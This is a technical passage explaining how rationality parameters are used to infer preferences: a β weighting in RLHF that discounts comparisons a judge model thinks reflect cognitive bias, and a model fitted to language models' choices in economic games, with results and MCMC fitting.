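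This approach works best when annotators make different mistakes. If nearly all of them are fooled by confident-sounding answers, their agreement will look like evidence that confident answers are better. The method could also infer the opposite of what annotators prefer unless it assumes, for instance, that most of them are right more often than wrong.

Some choices may not express any preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators sometimes give an answer only because the task requires one. A low β would give these choices less weight in training the reward model, but the model would still treat them as noisy reports of a preference the annotator never had.

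### Trusting some comparisons less

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* sets a separate β for each comparison. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then

β = σ(k × (t − D))

The threshold t sets how likely a choice must be to be biased before it loses much of its weight, and k sets how sharply the weight falls. With t = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice that the judge thinks has a 10 per cent chance of being biased gets β = 0.98, and one with a 90 per cent chance gets β = 0.02.

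The judge considers the person's answer as well as the question. In a well-known puzzle, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Most choose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The method gives that answer a low β and the correct one a high β.

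Because β depends on the choice itself, the formula is no longer a complete decision model. For example, if β is 0.98 for choosing the correct answer and 0.02 for choosing the other, and the correct answer scores 2 points higher, the probabilities of the two choices add up to 1.37 instead of 1. β makes more sense here as a weight for how much each comparison should influence the reward model.

The researchers tested the method on two sets of questions with known answers. The smaller has 205 questions covering eight biases, including anchoring, the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. The larger has about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. The researchers generated the comparisons themselves, without human annotators. In the main test, the biased answer won three times as often as the correct one. The table shows how often the trained model gave the correct answer to new questions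 from the larger set.

| Biased labels for each correct one | Fixed β = 1 | β adjusted for each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the language model answered correctly 42.4 per cent of the time. A second language model improved from 45.8 to 60.0 per cent with the adjusted β. On the smaller set, the improvement over the untrained model was 8.3 percentage points, but with only 21 test questions it was not statistically significant.

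Fixed values of β were bound to fail in the main test. If three in four labels favour the biased answer, a reward model with one β must score that answer higher, just as the observer with only the noisy model inferred that Omar loved doughnuts. With the example values of t and k, however, one correct label initially changes the scores about 18 times as much as three biased labels combined.

The extra information comes from the judge, so the improvement depends on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85 per cent accuracy, the method improved results by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four that it identified with less than 55 per cent accuracy, the improvement was at most 1 point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find which biases the judge tended to get backwards, and reversed its scores for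 those.

The method depends on outside knowledge of which choices are mistakes. Probability theory provides this for the Linda puzzle, but nothing similar exists for deciding whether a joke is funny or an apology is sincere. The researchers acknowledge that a language model risks paternalism when it overrides what people say they prefer, and they defend doing so only for biases that psychologists have studied for a long time.

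### Inferring what language models prefer

In October 2026, Abels and colleagues turned the method on language models themselves, as the choosers whose preferences an observer tries to infer. Their Preference-Behavior Model gives the chooser a utility function with three weights that add up to 1 when we ignore signs:

U = (w₁ × [(1 − h) × X + h × Y] − w₂ × |X − Y| + w₃ × E) / 10

X is the chooser's own earnings, Y is a partner's earnings, and E is an environmental outcome. The altruism parameter h is the share of the first weight that goes to the partner's earnings. The chooser dislikes inequality if w₂ is positive and likes it if w₂ is negative. Making the weights add up to 1 fixes the scale of the utilities, so the observer can estimate β separately.

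Five parameters then describe how the chooser decides.

| Parameter | Meaning | Value for a perfect planner |
|---|---|---|
| β | How closely choices follow the calculated values | Infinity |
| δ | Weight of each later round relative to the one before | 1 |
| ω | Probability of considering only the current round | 0 |
| b | Tendency to repeat the previous action, or to avoid it if negative | 0 |
| ε | Probability of a lapse, meaning a completely random choice | 0 |

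The combined choice rule is

P(a | s) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × p_full(a | s) + ω × p_one(a | s)] + ε/n

where n is the number of available actions. The probabilities p_full and p_one come from the same formula:

p(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a) + b × R(a))

R(a) is 1 if a repeats the previous action and 0 otherwise. Q counts all the remaining rounds, discounted by δ, for p_full, but only the current round for p_one. Suppose a chooser with 11 possible actions would contribute 4 tokens with probability 0.5 when looking ahead and 0.1 when not. If ω = 0.25 and ε = 0.11, the overall probability is 0.89 × (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1) + 0.01 = 0.37.

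Abels and colleagues had three language models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) play three games with a scripted partner. Each game lasts one to five rounds, and each player receives 10 tokens per round.

- In the Public Goods Game, a contributed token returns less than a token to the contributor but also benefits the partner.
- In the Collective-Risk Dilemma, the players may lose some of the tokens they kept if their joint contributions fall below a threshold.
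- In the Common-Pool Resource dilemma, they draw on a shared stock, which gives lower returns when they use it heavily and can collapse.

A low contribution might come from selfishness, failing to look ahead or caring little about later rounds. The researchers varied the length of the game, the payoffs, the environmental effects and the partner's rule across 500 scenarios per game, so that these explanations would often predict different choices. They repeated 100 scenarios ten times to measure how consistent the choices were.

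They also told the language models what to value, using 24 written profiles. A profile could include concern for the chooser's own earnings, the partner's, both equally, or neither. It could also include or leave out concern for the environment, and could favour equality, favour inequality or leave equality out. One profile expressed no concern for any of these, so it had no target weights. In a separate control condition, the language models received no instructions about what to value.

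### Markov chain Monte Carlo

With eight unknown numbers, the model is too large for a grid. Abels and colleagues instead used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that draw samples from a posterior without calculating all of it. The random walk of Ramachandran and Amir belongs to the same family. The version used here, Metropolis–Hastings, works as follows when steps in either direction are equally likely:

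1. Start with any combination of values.
2. Propose a random change to it.
3. Divide the posterior probability of the new combination by that of the old one. If the ratio is 1 or more, move to the new combination. Otherwise, move with probability equal to the ratio.
4. Record the current combination, whether or not it has changed, and return to step 2.

In the long run, the walk visits each combination in proportion to its posterior probability. The method doesn't need to compute the sum over all combinations that normalizes the posterior, because that sum cancels out of the ratio.

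Omar's table shows why this works. The likelihood was 0.576 for a tempted chooser who prefers the café and 0.081 for a noisy one who prefers doughnuts, and their priors were equal. The walk always accepts a proposed move from the noisy chooser to the tempted one, but accepts the reverse move with probability 0.081/0.576 = 0.14. It therefore spends about seven times as long on the tempted chooser, which matches the ratio of their posteriors, 0.77 to 0.11. To marginalise over decision models, the observer counts how many recorded samples have each preference.

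Walks can get stuck in one region, so Abels and colleagues ran four for each fit and recorded up to 50,000 samples from each walk. They included occasional long jumps between regions and checked every 1,000 samples whether the four walks agreed.

### What the fitted models could predict

The inferred preferences broadly matched the instructions. The correlation between the two was 0.92 in the Collective-Risk Dilemma, 0.89 in the Public Goods Game and 0.87 in the Common-Pool Resource dilemma. Extreme weights were easier to recover than intermediate ones. In the games, the average inferred weight on earnings was 0.47 for language models told to give earnings a weight of one third, and 0.48 for those told to give them a weight of one half. When the models were told to care only about the environment, the inferred weight was 0.99 in the Collective-Risk Dilemma but 0.42 in the Common-Pool Resource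 dilemma.

These comparisons can't show whether an error comes from the inference or the language model, since a language model may not adopt the values it is told to adopt. Abels and colleagues therefore tested the fitted models on choices in scenarios left out of the fitting. They used six measures of accuracy, including how often the fitted model's most probable action was the one chosen and how much probability it gave to the actual choice.

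In all three games, the joint model, which fits preferences and five decision parameters together, did better on all six measures than a version that kept the instructed preferences and fitted only the decision parameters. It also predicted behaviour better than a version that fitted preferences but assumed nearly perfect planning.

The researchers then used the parameters fitted in one game, unchanged, to predict choices in another, for a total of 18 transfers across the three language models. They compared these predictions with those of a planner that was given the instructed preferences and almost never made mistakes. The transferred model was at least as good at picking the most likely action in 15 of the 18 transfers, and it gave more probability to the actual choices in all 18. The second result is easy to achieve, because such a planner gives almost no probability to any unexpected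 action. Parameters fitted in the Collective-Risk Dilemma transferred best for all three language models.

Results from standard questionnaires carried over less well to the games. The researchers also gave the language models 15 sets of one-off choices, mostly taken from behavioural economics. In the control condition, these choices suggested that the language models valued a partner's earnings about as much as their own, but the altruism inferred from the games was close to zero. The difference remained in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning can't be the whole explanation.

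Abels and colleagues accept that fitting preferences and decision parameters together doesn't establish a unique way to separate them. They also removed a major source of confusion by telling the language models exactly how the partner would behave. With an unknown partner, a language model might contribute nothing because it wrongly expected to be exploited, and an observer who didn't account for that belief could mistake the choice for selfishness.
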